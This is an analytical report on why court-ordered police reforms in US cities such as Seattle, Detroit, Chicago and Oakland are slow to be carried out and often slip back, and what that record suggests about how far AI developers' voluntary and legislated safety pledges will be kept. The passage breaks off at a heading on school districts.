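# Why mandated institutional reforms go unimplemented, and what this predicts for AI safety pledges

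## What are consent decrees, structural court orders and AI safety pledges?

A structural court order requires an institution to change how it works. It can cover a police department's rules on force, its training, its records and how it investigates its own officers, whereas an ordinary order makes a defendant compensate a victim or stop a particular act. Many structural orders in the United States are consent decrees, which are settlements that a judge enters as court orders. The institution agrees to the terms, but if it breaks them after the judge has signed, the court can find it in contempt, meaning that it disobeyed a court order, and impose fines or stronger measures. The most extreme is receivership, in which the court transfers control of all or part of the institution to an outside manager.

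An AI safety pledge is a public commitment by an AI developer about testing, security, disclosure or limits on development, whether or not a law makes it binding. Pledges and decrees differ greatly in law, but in both an organisation undertakes to change its own conduct and may fail to do so. The implementation gap is the difference between what an organisation commits to and what it does. Judges, monitors and researchers have recorded that gap in police departments, prisons and schools for decades. The main AI pledges go back only to 2023, so the older record is a natural source of guidance, although how far it applies to private companies is debatable.

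### Where structural orders came from

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that segregated public schools violate the Constitution. In 1955 it left local federal judges to supervise desegregation, and over the following years they came to oversee attendance zones, bus routes and teacher assignments. From around 1970, judges applied the same method to prisons and mental hospitals. In 1972, a judge set standards for Alabama's mental hospitals that were detailed enough to specify staffing ratios.

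Police departments came under these orders later, mainly because hardly anyone had the right to sue for one. *Structural Reform Litigation in American Police Departments* (Rushin, 2015) traces this obstacle to two rulings. In 1980 an appeals court held that the Justice Department could not seek such an order against a police department unless Congress authorised it. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that a man could not sue for an order to stop Los Angeles officers from using chokeholds, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again.

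In March 1991, a bystander filmed Los Angeles officers beating a motorist named Rodney King. A commission that investigated the police department found that the department had upheld 42 of 2,152 public complaints of excessive force. Congress responded in 1994 with a statute that lets the US Attorney General sue a police agency over a "pattern or practice" of unconstitutional conduct. Few people noticed the provision, and Rushin found no mention of it when he searched the *New York Times* for 1994 and 1995.

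Congress gave no guidance on which reforms the Justice Department could demand, so the staff of its Civil Rights Division worked out a programme themselves. *The Justice Department's Pattern-or-Practice Police Reform Program, 1994–2017*, by the criminologist Walker (2022), reports that they investigated 69 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies in that period and reached 40 formal settlements. Twenty were consent decrees and twenty were memoranda of agreement, some of which had almost the same terms as a decree but no enforcement mechanism. The department also sent technical assistance letters, which only recommend reforms. Miami and Cleveland each received one under President George W. Bush, and in both cities the department later had to open a new investigation and obtain a much more demanding settlement. Walker reads this as a strong hint that troubled police departments need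 coercion, but the evidence comes from two cities, and he allows that investigators may have missed some of the abuse the first time.

### One decree from start to finish

Rushin divides a police case into six stages: case selection, preliminary inquiry, formal investigation, settlement negotiations, appointment of a monitor, and monitored reform. Seattle's case went through all six.

*Federal Judge Ends Consent Decree Oversight of Seattle Police Department* (Sundberg, 2025) begins with the death of John T. Williams, a deaf Indigenous woodcarver whom a Seattle officer shot and killed in August 2010. The Justice Department opened a formal investigation on 31 March 2011. Its investigators held hundreds of interviews and took a random sample of the police department's own use-of-force reports. That December the Justice Department announced that when Seattle officers used force, they did so unconstitutionally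 nearly 20% of the time, and that 57% of their baton use was unnecessary or excessive. The police department had barely supervised the use of force, sending only five of about 1,230 force reports written over 27 months for further review. The investigators made no finding of discriminatory policing, though they said that some practices raised serious concerns.

After findings like these, the two sides negotiate. On 27 July 2012 the Justice Department sued the city and filed an already negotiated settlement the same day. It had 230 paragraphs, according to the City of Seattle's *Consent Decree Timeline*, and covered the use of force, stops and detentions, biased policing, supervision, and crisis intervention (how officers deal with people in a mental health or similar crisis). Judge James Robart at first approved it only provisionally and had the parties strengthen the oversight provisions,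 according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. City of Seattle*.

In October 2012 Robart approved Merrick Bobb as independent monitor, the outside person or team that checks and reports whether an institution is carrying out a decree. According to Walker, monitors also advise police departments on new policies, mediate between the department, the Justice Department and the court, and in two known cases exposed police managers who were openly resisting the reforms.

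Most of the early work was writing documents. The monitor submitted a new use-of-force policy to Judge Robart in November 2013, sixteen months after the settlement, and the accompanying training materials the following year. More policies and manuals followed from 2015 to 2017. In September 2016 the monitor reported that officers were using moderate and serious force less often, and in January 2018 Robart declared the city in "full and effective compliance".

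That phrase is the Seattle decree's term for substantial compliance, the standard for release. In police cases, the Justice Department has generally used a threshold of about 95% compliance with the required reforms, which a department typically has to maintain for two years. The January 2018 ruling therefore started a two-year period in which Seattle had to stay in compliance.

Seattle's police department fired an officer for punching a handcuffed woman and fracturing a bone near her eye, but had to take the officer back after an arbitration required by the police union's contract, according to Cascade PBS's *Judge ends federal oversight of Seattle police after 13 years* (2025). In May 2019 Judge Robart found the city partly out of compliance, because a new union contract had changed the city's police accountability law and left the old arbitration system largely intact. The Justice Department,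 which had brought the case, suggested that this kind of accountability fell outside the decree. A year later the city and the Justice Department asked Robart to end large parts of the decree anyway. The city withdrew the request within weeks, after its officers used force against crowds protesting the killing of George Floyd. In June 2020 another federal judge temporarily barred the officers from using pepper spray, tear gas and projectiles.

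By 2023 the two sides wanted a narrower agreement to replace the decree. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *United States of America v. City of Seattle* (2023), Robart ended most of the city's obligations but refused the replacement: a decree is an order of the court, so the court decides when it is over. Robart also set component deadlines, dates by which single parts of a reform are due, as distinct from the final deadline for the whole. The city had 90 days to draft a new crowd-control policy, for example, and until 15 December 2023 to file a plan for identifying racial disparities. There was no date for the end of the case. In October 2024 Robart was still complaining about the crowd-control policy and told the city that it would stay under the decree until it "gets it done". (The city's own timeline has the judge at that hearing praising the police department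 and promising not to stand in the way of an ending.)

Robart approved the policy on 3 September 2025 and released the city from the decree the same day, 13 years after the settlement. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting City of Seattle's Motion to Terminate Consent Decree* (2025), which the city attorney's office drafted and Robart signed, states that the police had complied with every requirement for more than two years. In 2023, slightly less than two years before the order, Robart had found that the city had not yet shown sustained compliance in its use of force against crowds. Both statements can be true if the police began complying before the 2023 ruling, but they also fit Walker's observation that the meaning of full compliance has been flexible in practice.

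Release from a decree removes the monitor and the threat of contempt, which are the main outside checks against backsliding, the return of old practices after oversight ends. Seattle's relapse in 2020 was different because the decree was still in force, so the judge could respond by keeping the case open, and did.

### Kinds of AI safety pledge

The loosest pledges are those that companies make jointly at a government's invitation. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the terms. The companies promised to have testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, which is called red-teaming, and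 to share information about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments concerned labelling AI-generated content, reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do, studying risks to society, and applying AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

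Only some of these commitments are concrete. It is hard to say, for example, what would break a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Nobody was assigned to monitor the companies, and there was no penalty for falling short. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

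At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of joint commitments. The UK government announced 16 signatories, including companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, which outsiders could check. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, lets each company set its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors". It also lets a company change its approach later if it publicly explains the change.

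A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Some companies had one before Seoul. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. A framework usually names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and says how the company will test for them and which safeguards it will then need. Evidence that a company has followed its framework appears mostly in its system cards, which developers publish with their models to report tests and safeguards. A framework is no more enforceable than the joint commitments. It constrains a company slightly more only because it is specific enough for outsiders to notice when the company breaks it, and the company can still rewrite it.

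The most binding kind of pledge is a safety framework that a law obliges the company to follow. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework and keep to it. Developers write their own frameworks and can amend them, but a state official can take them to court for breaking whatever version is in force. Seattle, by contrast, could not write or amend its police consent decree on its own.

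### Decrees and pledges side by side

| | Police consent decree | Joint voluntary commitments | A company's own framework | A framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the terms?** | The Justice Department and the city negotiate them, and a judge approves them | Governments and companies together | The company | The company, on subjects that the law lists |
| **Who checks?** | An independent monitor, who reports to the judge | Nobody has the task; outsiders can read what companies publish | The company, and outsiders who read what it publishes | State officials, from what the company publishes and reports; there is no court-style monitor |
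| **Who can punish a breach?** | The judge, through contempt | Nobody | Nobody, under the framework itself | California's attorney general, by suing for civil penalties |
| **Who can change the terms?** | The judge, usually at the parties' request | Seoul: each company can change its approach if it explains why. White House: no stated procedure | The company | The company can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons; only a change in the law can remove the duty to have one |
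| **How does it end?** | The judge releases the city after sustained compliance, typically two years | White House: when regulation covers the same issues. Seoul: no stated end | When the company withdraws it | When the law changes, or the company no longer falls under it |

The fourth row may matter most. In 2023 a judge refused new terms that both Seattle and the Justice Department wanted. No AI developer needs comparable outside approval to revise its framework, even under SB 53.

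### Adoption, practice and results

Saying that an organisation has "complied" can mean at least three things: it has adopted the required policy, office or document; its staff have changed their daily practice; or its results have improved (for example, officers injure fewer people). Paper compliance means adopting the required policy, office or document without changing daily practice.

The City of Minneapolis' *Consent decree explained* defines compliance as making every required change to policy, training, technology and operations, and showing that the changes have produced measurably constitutional policing. Actual decrees vary in what they require. On "bias-free policing", Seattle had agreed to revise a policy, develop training and impress on officers that discrimination was unacceptable. Robart pointed out in a footnote to the 2023 ruling that this did not include eliminating racial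 disparities in enforcement, so the same ruling could find sustained compliance on bias-free policing and tell the city to do more about those disparities. Afterwards Black people, about 7% of Seattle's residents, still made up roughly 40% of the people its officers stopped to investigate, according to The Columbian's *Seattle police use of force nears all time lows*. This shows how little a finding of compliance can reveal about results when the terms concern policies and training. The disparity does not by itself prove that officers discriminated, and Robart noted that some disparities arise before the police are involved.

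On the use of force, the answers agree more closely. Seattle adopted a new policy and trained its officers on it, and serious uses of force fell by 60%, according to the Justice Department's 2023 announcement *Following Significant Policing Reform Progress, Federal Judge Terminates Most Consent Decree Provisions*. The figure has no comparison city, so it doesn't show how much of the fall the decree caused.

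For an AI developer, adoption means publishing a framework. Practice means running the promised tests before a release and holding the model back if it crosses a threshold. Outsiders can confirm in minutes that a framework has been published, but they mostly have to take the company's word that it is being followed. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, they gave credit only for what a company had documented in public, and they acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it. Results are even harder to judge, because the frameworks mostly concern disasters that have not happened. A year without one could mean that the safeguards worked or that the danger was small that year anyway.

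## How often are court-ordered reforms completed, and how long do they take?

Most police departments that settle with the Justice Department eventually leave federal oversight. Chanin (2014), in *Implementing Pattern or Practice Police Reform*, cites a 2011 Justice Department count in which 18 of the 20 jurisdictions that settled before 2008 had left. That is a better record than most scholars of administrative reform would expect, since large mandated changes tend to stall. The count does not show how long the departments took to leave, or how much of the required reform they had completed by then.

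### Five departments and their deadlines

Chanin compared Pittsburgh, Washington, Cincinnati, Detroit and Prince George's County, Maryland. The Justice Department had found a pattern of unlawful force in all five, and the settlements required many of the same changes on similar timetables. Chanin relied mainly on the progress reports that monitors publish each quarter, and also interviewed 28 people involved, including monitors, police leaders and Justice Department lawyers.

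He timed three parts of each settlement. The first was the use-of-force rules, which covered when officers may use force and how the department reports and investigates each incident. The second was an early-warning system, a database that tracks complaints against each officer and the officer's uses of force so supervisors can step in early. The third was the handling of citizens' complaints.

The deadlines for the use-of-force rules ranged from three to six months, and all five departments missed them. Pittsburgh was much faster than the others. Washington needed 84 months, and Detroit had still not finished when Chanin wrote. Writing the policy was usually the easier part. Cincinnati had an approved policy six months after the monitor's first review, but spent nearly two years arguing with the Justice Department over how much officers had to write when they took someone to the ground without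 injury. The Justice Department gave way on a trial basis. After five years, Washington officers had filed only 36% of the required force reports, and fewer than 60% of those were good enough.

Complaint handling followed the same pattern. Departments readily changed who could file a complaint and how, which Chanin calls "low hanging fruit", but found it much harder to close cases on time. The settlements gave investigators 90 days, and after three years no department was consistently meeting that limit more than 56% of the time.

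Early-warning systems are expensive to build, and they work only if supervisors act on the data. The table lists how long each department took to reach compliance on its system and how long its whole case lasted.

| Department | Early-warning system | Planned length of oversight | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 29 months | 5 years | 5 years 4 months, and nearly 3 more for complaint investigations |
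| Cincinnati | 43 months | 5 years | 5 years |
| Prince George's County | 60 months | 3 years | 5 years |
| Washington | 84 months | 5 years | 7 years |
| Detroit | 97 months | 5 years | 11 years, and 19 more months of transition |

Only Cincinnati met its final deadline, and nobody punished departments for missing the deadlines for individual components. Chanin attributes much of the variation among departments to police leadership, money and political support.

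In Washington and Prince George's County, the early-warning system took the full length of the agreement to reach compliance, just as the monitor was leaving. Chanin found that four of the five departments had at least one component that took the entire period. He objects that this gave monitors no chance to see whether the department could keep the reform going.

### How Detroit's case ended

Chanin's abstract states that all five departments reached substantial compliance within five to seven years, but the body of the article says that four did and that Detroit was still under oversight. The error in the abstract may come from his dissertation, *Negotiated Justice* (Chanin, 2011), which covered the other four departments and reported that they had won release within five to seven years. The body of the later article was also slightly out of date, because a judge had ended Detroit's decree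 on 25 August 2014 and the journal accepted the article on 29 September. The abstract is still wrong, because Detroit had taken eleven years.

Detroit agreed in June 2003 to finish in five years. In 2009 it had complied with only 36% of the settlement, and the monitor, Sheryl Robinson Wood, lost her job after her inappropriate relationship with the former mayor, Kwame Kilpatrick, was exposed. Less than two years later, under a new monitoring team, compliance was 72%. The new team may have got the department to do more, or it may have graded differently, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

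When Judge Avern Cohn ended the decree in 2014, the Detroit police had met about 90% of its terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge orders end to federal oversight of Detroit police* (2014). The Justice Department has generally asked for about 95%, but it still found substantial compliance, according to White's *Court-ordered oversight of Detroit police ends* (2014), and the court-appointed monitor left. After a transition period, Cohn (2016) dismissed the case on 31 March 2016, relying on both sides' statements that Detroit had done everything the transition agreement required.

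Police Chief James Craig said the 13 years of oversight had created a "constitutional" department and cost the city about $50 million, according to Michigan Public (2016). He also complained that in the later years the monitor had resisted changes the department wanted, such as body cameras.

### Policy, training and practice in Chicago

Chicago's decree shows the order in which reforms get done more exactly, because its monitor, the lawyer Maggie Hickey, grades each paragraph separately. Illinois's attorney general, rather than the Justice Department, sued the city in 2017, and the decree took effect on 1 March 2019. Hickey uses three levels of compliance. According to *Independent Monitoring Report 13* (Hickey, 2026), preliminary compliance typically means that the city has written a policy that satisfies the decree, secondary compliance means that it has adequately trained its staff on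 the policy, and full compliance means that it has put the reform into practice. The city has to prove each level, and a paragraph without enough proof counts as non-compliant even if the city has made real efforts.

The same monitoring report can therefore lead to very different headlines. In October 2026, Hecke's *CPD reaches preliminary compliance with 99% of federal consent decree requirements* (2026) and WTTW News' *CPD Now in Full Compliance With 32% of Consent Decree* (2026) described the same report. The 99% figure for preliminary compliance covers the 552 original paragraphs that the monitor grades. The 32% figure for full compliance covers all 609, including 57 newer ones, mainly about street stops.

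The levels are cumulative, so a paragraph in full compliance also counts towards the two levels below it.

| Level reached | What the city usually has to show | Original paragraphs, December 2025 | Original paragraphs, June 2026 | Newer paragraphs, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least preliminary | A written policy | 97% | 99% | 79% |
| At least secondary | Training | 72% | 78% | 18% |
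| Full | Changed practice | 26% | 34% | 9% |

The city is carrying out the newer paragraphs in the same order but is further behind on them. In June 2026, across all 609 paragraphs, it had a policy but had not completed training for about 25%, and had completed training but not put the reform into practice for another 41%. On this scale, an AI developer that had only published a safety framework would be in preliminary compliance.

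Reaching that first level can take very little. In late 2025 the Chicago police reached it on six paragraphs about crisis intervention by settling on a working definition of "timely". They were still sending specially trained officers to fewer crisis calls than the decree requires.

Full compliance came slowly at first but has recently sped up. The department had fully complied with 9% of the decree by mid-2024, more than five years in, and 16% by the end of that year, according to WTTW News' *After 6 Years, CPD Now in Compliance With 16% of Consent Decree*. The figure was 25% at the end of 2025 and 32% six months later. Of the original paragraphs, 42 reached full compliance in the first half of 2026, compared with 18 in the previous six months. If the department keeps to its average pace since mid-2024, it will reach 95% around the end of 2031, and it will then have to stay in compliance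 for one or two more years. This projection is crude, because the remaining paragraphs may be the hardest, or the recent acceleration may continue.

CBS News described the monitor's fourth report as one of at least ten expected over the first five years. In 2022, the parties agreed that the decree would last at least eight years, which means at least sixteen reports.

Departments do not always finish the written work first. Chicago's decree gave the city 180 days to produce a plan for staffing crisis calls with trained officers, and a year to produce one for its data systems. Both were still drafts in April 2026, more than six years late. In *April Progress Report*, O'Malley (2026), the police department's chief of staff, was still updating the mayor's office and the city council on the department's early-warning system in May 2026, 86 months after the decree took effect. By month 86, four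 of Chanin's five departments had reached compliance on theirs.

The gap between planning a reform and carrying it out is clearest in supervision. The decree calls for each officer to have a consistent supervisor without too many subordinates. The city has finished its plan for this, which was due by January 2020, but at the end of 2025 the arrangement was still being piloted and had not reached all 22 police districts. Supervisors told the monitoring team that staff shortages and heavy workloads kept them from going to scenes, mentoring officers and evaluating them on time.

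The overall percentage can also be high even when one important paragraph is in dispute. Hickey's team praised the department for putting new policies on shootings and deaths involving officers into effect on 30 June 2026. That November, the reform groups whose pressure had led to the decree said the department was violating it by refusing to let an outside agency investigate deaths that officers cause. They planned to ask the judge to order compliance with what they regard as a core reform, according to WTTW News' *CPD’s Refusal to Allow Outside Agency to Investigate Deaths Caused by Officers* (2026).

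### Oakland's 23 years

The longest police case in US history ended on 29 September 2026. It began in 2000, when a rookie officer in Oakland, California, reported abuses by a group of colleagues known as the Riders. Prosecutors charged four of them with assaulting people, planting evidence and making false arrests. None was convicted, because juries deadlocked or acquitted in three cases and the fourth man is a fugitive. The Justice Department did not bring the reform case, which was a class action involving 119 people. In 2003 the city settled it for $11 million and accepted what became a list of 51 reform tasks, overseen by a monitor and a federal judge (ABC News, *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years*, 2026).

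The Oakland Police Department's first monitoring team served for the seven years of the original reform agreement, until January 2010, according to the City of Oakland's *OPD Independent Monitor Report (2010-2025)*. Oversight continued for more than sixteen years after that. Oakland has had 16 police chiefs during the case.

In 2022 Judge William Orrick let the department begin a one-year probation, normally the last step before release. He soon had to extend it. An outside report had described how the department mishandled two officers' misconduct cases, and the city fired the police chief. At a hearing in May 2026, Orrick admitted he had "jumped the gun", according to *Calif. Police Agency Nears End of Decades-Long Reform Oversight*.

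By that hearing, the monitor, Robert Warshaw, had found the department in compliance with all 51 tasks for the first time. He singled out three that had still been a problem in 2022, Courthouse News reported: finishing internal investigations on time, handling citizens' complaints properly, and disciplining officers consistently. In September he reported that the department had slipped again on finishing investigations on time, completing fewer than the required 85% of serious misconduct investigations within 180 days.

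Judge Orrick ended the Oakland police case after the department had been in complete compliance for about four months, whereas Justice Department decrees typically require two years. Some civil rights groups had asked him to wait at least another year. The plaintiffs' own lawyers pointed out the lapse but did not oppose release. KQED's *A New Beginning* (2026) reports that Orrick said the court now had to "get out of the way" and leave the department to Oakland's people and leaders. A civilian police commission, which voters created in 2016, remains.

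In several cities, the investigation and discipline of officers have been among the last reforms completed. In Pittsburgh, the Justice Department monitored the complaint-investigation office for nearly three years after the rest of the case had ended. Seattle fell out of compliance in 2019 over how it disciplined officers. In October 2026, Judge James Bredar praised Baltimore's progress but would not release its police from the consent decree, citing a shortage of officers and a disciplinary system that needed an overhaul (Mann, 2026, *Officer shortage, backlog of misconduct cases holding up Baltimore Police consent decree*).

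Chicago is a partial exception. Of the 42 paragraphs that reached full compliance there in early 2026, 13 concerned accountability and transparency, more than any other subject. Chanin found that departments generally struggled most with whatever had prompted the investigation. The long delay in Pittsburgh fits that pattern, because the investigation there was prompted by the city's failure to investigate misconduct promptly and independently.

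### How far the completion times can be trusted

All these figures come from a small number of police departments. Prison cases, in which judges have sometimes gone as far as receivership, have a separate record. By Walker's count, the whole federal police reform programme had produced only 40 settlements by 2017, half of them consent decrees. Chanin started with 27 places where the Justice Department had identified a pattern of misconduct. He excluded 13 that had settled after the start of 2008, too recently to judge, seven for which he could not get monitors' reports, and New Jersey and Los Angeles, which he lacked the time and resources to cover.

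The seven places without reports are the biggest worry. Some settlements never had an independent monitor, so a study built on monitors' reports tends to miss the departments that had the least outside scrutiny. If monitors help reform, as Chanin believes, then the five places he studied probably did better than the ones he could not. Chanin acknowledges the risk of selection bias, but replies that the Justice Department has used nearly the same package of reforms everywhere. That is a fair reason to compare monitored cities with each other, but much weaker evidence about cities where nobody published progress reports.

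Five cases are also too few to show whether court enforcement speeds up reform. Pittsburgh and Detroit had consent decrees and finished late. Cincinnati, which finished on time, had only a memorandum of agreement with the Justice Department. But it also had a parallel settlement with community groups and the police union, and a federal judge intervened when the police and the monitor came into conflict.

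Averaging only closed cases also makes reform look faster than it is, because it leaves out slow cases that are still open. In early 2014, that method would have given five to seven years for Chanin's group of cases, excluding Detroit, which was still open. Detroit's decree then ended after 11 years, Seattle's after 13 and Oakland's settlement after 23. Chicago's decree has run for more than seven years, and about two-thirds of its paragraphs are still short of full compliance. Oakland is an extreme case and these cities are not a random sample, but the five-to-seven-year figure seems to reflect the faster early cases rather than the typical one.

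People also have some latitude in judging whether a reform is "completed". In Chanin's five departments, the monitors set the parameters for compliance. In Prince George's County, the monitor seems to have declared substantial compliance because the final deadline was approaching, despite signs that the department still needed oversight. Detroit left its decree with about a tenth of the terms unmet, and Oakland left while failing a task it had passed in May. Release can also come late, as it did in Seattle if the final order there is right.

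## Do completed reforms change behaviour, and do the changes last?

Cincinnati's police used much less force after their federally supervised reform, and the improvement continued after the oversight ended. In Pittsburgh, many of the gains seem to have been lost. Nobody knows which result is more typical, because few people have studied the question. Kelly, Childress and Rich reported in *What Happens When Police Are Forced to Reform?* (2015) that the Justice Department had not studied the long-term results in the departments it reformed. Walker (2022) judged the evaluations of individual departments mostly favourable, but found no study of the programme as a whole.

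### Lawsuits and killings

The Justice Department picks police departments for consent decrees because they are in trouble, so researchers cannot assign the decrees at random. The next best method is to follow many departments over several years and compare those with and without a decree.

Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police consent decrees and section 1983 civil rights litigation*, studied federal civil rights suits filed against the police in 23 jurisdictions. All 23 came under federal intervention, but in different years, so those not yet under it could serve as a comparison group. Suits fell by 23% to 43%, depending on the statistical model, according to Lehman (2023), in *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?*. When Powell and colleagues kept only the departments that had finished their decrees by 2008, the drop was about as large but no longer statistically significant, meaning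 that chance could plausibly explain it. That may only reflect the smaller sample, but these departments matter most for judging whether reforms last. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance warns in a summary that the protective effect may fade. Powell called the results "preliminary" in the press release *Do consent decrees adequately address police misconduct?* (2017).

Police killings are a more direct measure than lawsuits. Goh (2020) studied them in more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, using Fatal Encounters, a database that draws on public records, news reports and crowd-sourcing. Of these departments, 36 had experienced some kind of federal intervention. Killings fell by 29% where a court had appointed a monitor, while decrees without a monitor made no significant difference. Where the Justice Department had only sent a non-binding technical assistance letter, killings rose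 by 85%. Goh suggests that departments may have treated the letters as a token punishment.

These results are too fragile to be strong evidence that an order needs someone to check compliance. Lehman points out that New York's police had a monitor but no consent decree, and that without New York the drop is about the same size but no longer statistically significant. Killings also appear to have been falling in some departments before the monitor arrived. The 85% rise comes from only some of the 36 departments, and the letters may have gone to places that were getting worse anyway.

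The newest broad review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), pooled 18 studies of attempts to reduce police use of force. It adds little about decrees themselves, because only one study concerned federal oversight or court rulings and more than half were about body cameras. On average, force fell by 11% and complaints by 18%, but neither result was statistically significant. Some individual reforms that decrees often require have better support. In two randomised trials cited in the review, training officers to calm confrontations cut their use of force by roughly 30% to 50%.

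Jefferys and colleagues also found that researchers rarely check whether a department has carried out the reform they are evaluating. A disappointing result could therefore mean either that the reform doesn't work or that the department never carried it out.

The review offers only weak evidence against coercion. Force and complaints fell by 31% in the two studies where participation was voluntary and did not change significantly in the ten where it was mandatory, but the difference between the two groups is not itself significant. "Mandatory" also seldom meant that a court had ordered it, since only one of the 18 studies concerned federal oversight or court rulings. The average change for the mandatory studies may also be a misprint. The review gives it as a fall of 0.1%, but the confidence interval runs from a 27% fall to a 16% rise, which would normally put the average at a fall of several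 per cent.

### Los Angeles and Chicago

Studies of a single city can look at more than one outcome. For *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree*, Stone, Foglesong and Cole (2009) surveyed officers and recently arrested people, among others, and held focus groups with officers, officials and residents. They found the police department "much changed" after eight years, especially in the last four or five. According to the summary in Chanin's *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (2015), officers were using less force, racial profiling had declined, and public opinion of the police had improved.

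Los Angeles had no comparison city, and William Bratton became police chief in 2002, a year after the decree took effect, so good leadership could explain the improvement about as well as the decree could. Bratton also had a reason to want a favourable report. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Study LAPD Capable of Improving*, he hoped it would help convince the judge to end the decree.

In a much less encouraging study of Chicago, Lehman concludes that the decree there has had little or no measurable effect. Police filed an average of 381 force reports a month before it took effect in 2019 and 337 afterwards. Residents' trust in the police rose only from 5.8 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale. Killings by police had dropped steeply, but the drop began around 2015, well before the decree.

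But in mid-2022 Chicago had reached full compliance on only 23 of the 503 paragraphs then under review. Lehman's figures show how little changed in the first four years of a decree that the city had mostly not put into practice, so they can't show what completed reforms would do. The comparison also starts in 2019, but Chicago had begun reforming its police under the threat of federal action after it released a video in 2015 of an officer killing the teenager Laquan McDonald. Any improvement from those earlier reforms is therefore counted as part of the baseline.

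Lehman concedes that there is no control group but argues that whether conduct improved matters more. That is a reasonable standard for a Chicago resident, but it is not enough for deciding whether another city should have a decree, because conduct in Chicago might have been worse without one.

### Why complaint counts are hard to read

Complaints may rise because officers are behaving worse, because the police department has made it easier to complain, as these settlements usually require, or because residents have begun to think someone will listen. Chicago received 80 or 90 complaints a week before its decree and just over 100 afterwards. Lehman concedes that the decree's reporting rules could account for the increase.

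A fall in complaints is also hard to interpret. Pittsburgh's officers used force 1,900 times in 2005 and 2,727 times in 2013, yet complaints about excessive force fell from 126 in 2006 to 48 in 2014. Experts told Kelly and colleagues that residents might be losing faith that anyone would deal with their complaints.

Force counts have a similar weakness because they depend on officers reporting what they did. If officers start reporting more fully, recorded force will rise even if their behaviour hasn't changed. In Washington, according to Chanin, the monitor's final report in 2008 found that officers had completed 86% to 91% of force reports, so some were still missing when oversight ended. In Prince George's County, recorded uses of force rose from 303 in 2010 to 555 in 2014, after federal oversight had ended. The police chief attributed this to a broader definition of force and a growing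 population. It is therefore hard to interpret Kelly and colleagues' main finding that force increased in five of the ten departments with enough data and held steady or fell in the other five.

Police killings are harder to hide, but most departments have too few in a year to show a trend. The evidence is more convincing when several different measures agree than when it rests on any one of them.

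### Three cities after oversight ended

Chanin wanted to know what happened after federal oversight ended. Eleven of the 24 jurisdictions that came under federal oversight between 1994 and 2008 had reached substantial compliance, but only Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati were willing or able to share figures on outcomes.

| | Pittsburgh | Washington | Cincinnati |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight ended** | 2002, except for complaint investigations | 2008 | 2007 |
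| **Allegations against officers** | 556 a year under the decree, 822 a year in the six years after it | 771 in 2007, 1,259 in 2009 | Excessive-force allegations 36% lower in 2012 than in 2006 |
| **Force incidents** | 1,033 a year in 2003–2005, 1,427 a year in 2006–2012 | Up 162% from 2005 to 2007, then a sharp fall; up 23% in 2012 | Down 46% from 2002 to 2012 |
| **Other signs** | Less discipline of officers | Lower payouts in lawsuits over force, but more than 90 officers arrested in 2009–2012 | Fewer injuries to officers |

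Pittsburgh looked like a success at first. Researchers from the Vera Institute of Justice, a non-profit, returned about a year after most of the decree had ended. They found that officers resented the process, but that the early-warning system, new training and regular inspections were still running. They concluded that the main changes had survived.

The deterioration became clearer later. Robert McNeilly, the chief who had carried out the reforms, left in January 2006 after long-running conflict with the incoming mayor. Officers used force 38% more often over the next seven years than in the previous three, although crime was falling. In 2009 the police arrested several hundred people at protests against a G-20 summit, and the city's independent police review board opened an investigation. The mayor's office went to court to keep documents from the board, and the mayor replaced five of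 the board's seven members. By 2014 a new mayor was warning that the police were "on the verge of another consent decree".

Chanin thinks the change of leadership helps to explain the decline. But the court ended its last remaining supervision, of the office that investigates complaints, in 2005, only months before McNeilly left, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Allegations had also been rising while the decree was in force, so backsliding may not account for the whole increase after 2002. Chanin's figures on the use of force in Pittsburgh begin in 2003, so they can't show whether officers used less force under the decree than before it.

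The evidence from Washington conflicts. Allegations against officers rose by an average of 15% a year during the reform, which could mean that the new complaint process was working. Chanin doubts that easier filing can explain the jump after oversight ended, but had only two years of figures. Meanwhile, the city was paying out less in lawsuits over force, excluding cases from two large protests. The arrests of more than 90 officers led Walker to question whether the city's accountability procedures, including its early-warning system, were working at all.

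In Cincinnati, police use of force fell by almost half in ten years while crime stayed roughly level. Complaints also fell, even though the settlement had made complaining much easier by letting people phone, email or stay anonymous instead of having to go to a police station. This is the best evidence that a police department can keep its reforms after the monitor leaves. Cincinnati's reform was unusually broad, partly because of a separate agreement with community groups and the police union, so cities that sign only the standard federal settlement may not do as well.

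Chanin draws no causal conclusions from these figures. Many of them do not go back to the years before the reform, Washington changed how it counted uses of force, and there are no comparison cities to show what would have happened without federal intervention. We also cannot tell how the eight jurisdictions that did not supply figures fared. They may have had something to hide, or they may just have kept poor records.

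### School districts after court orders

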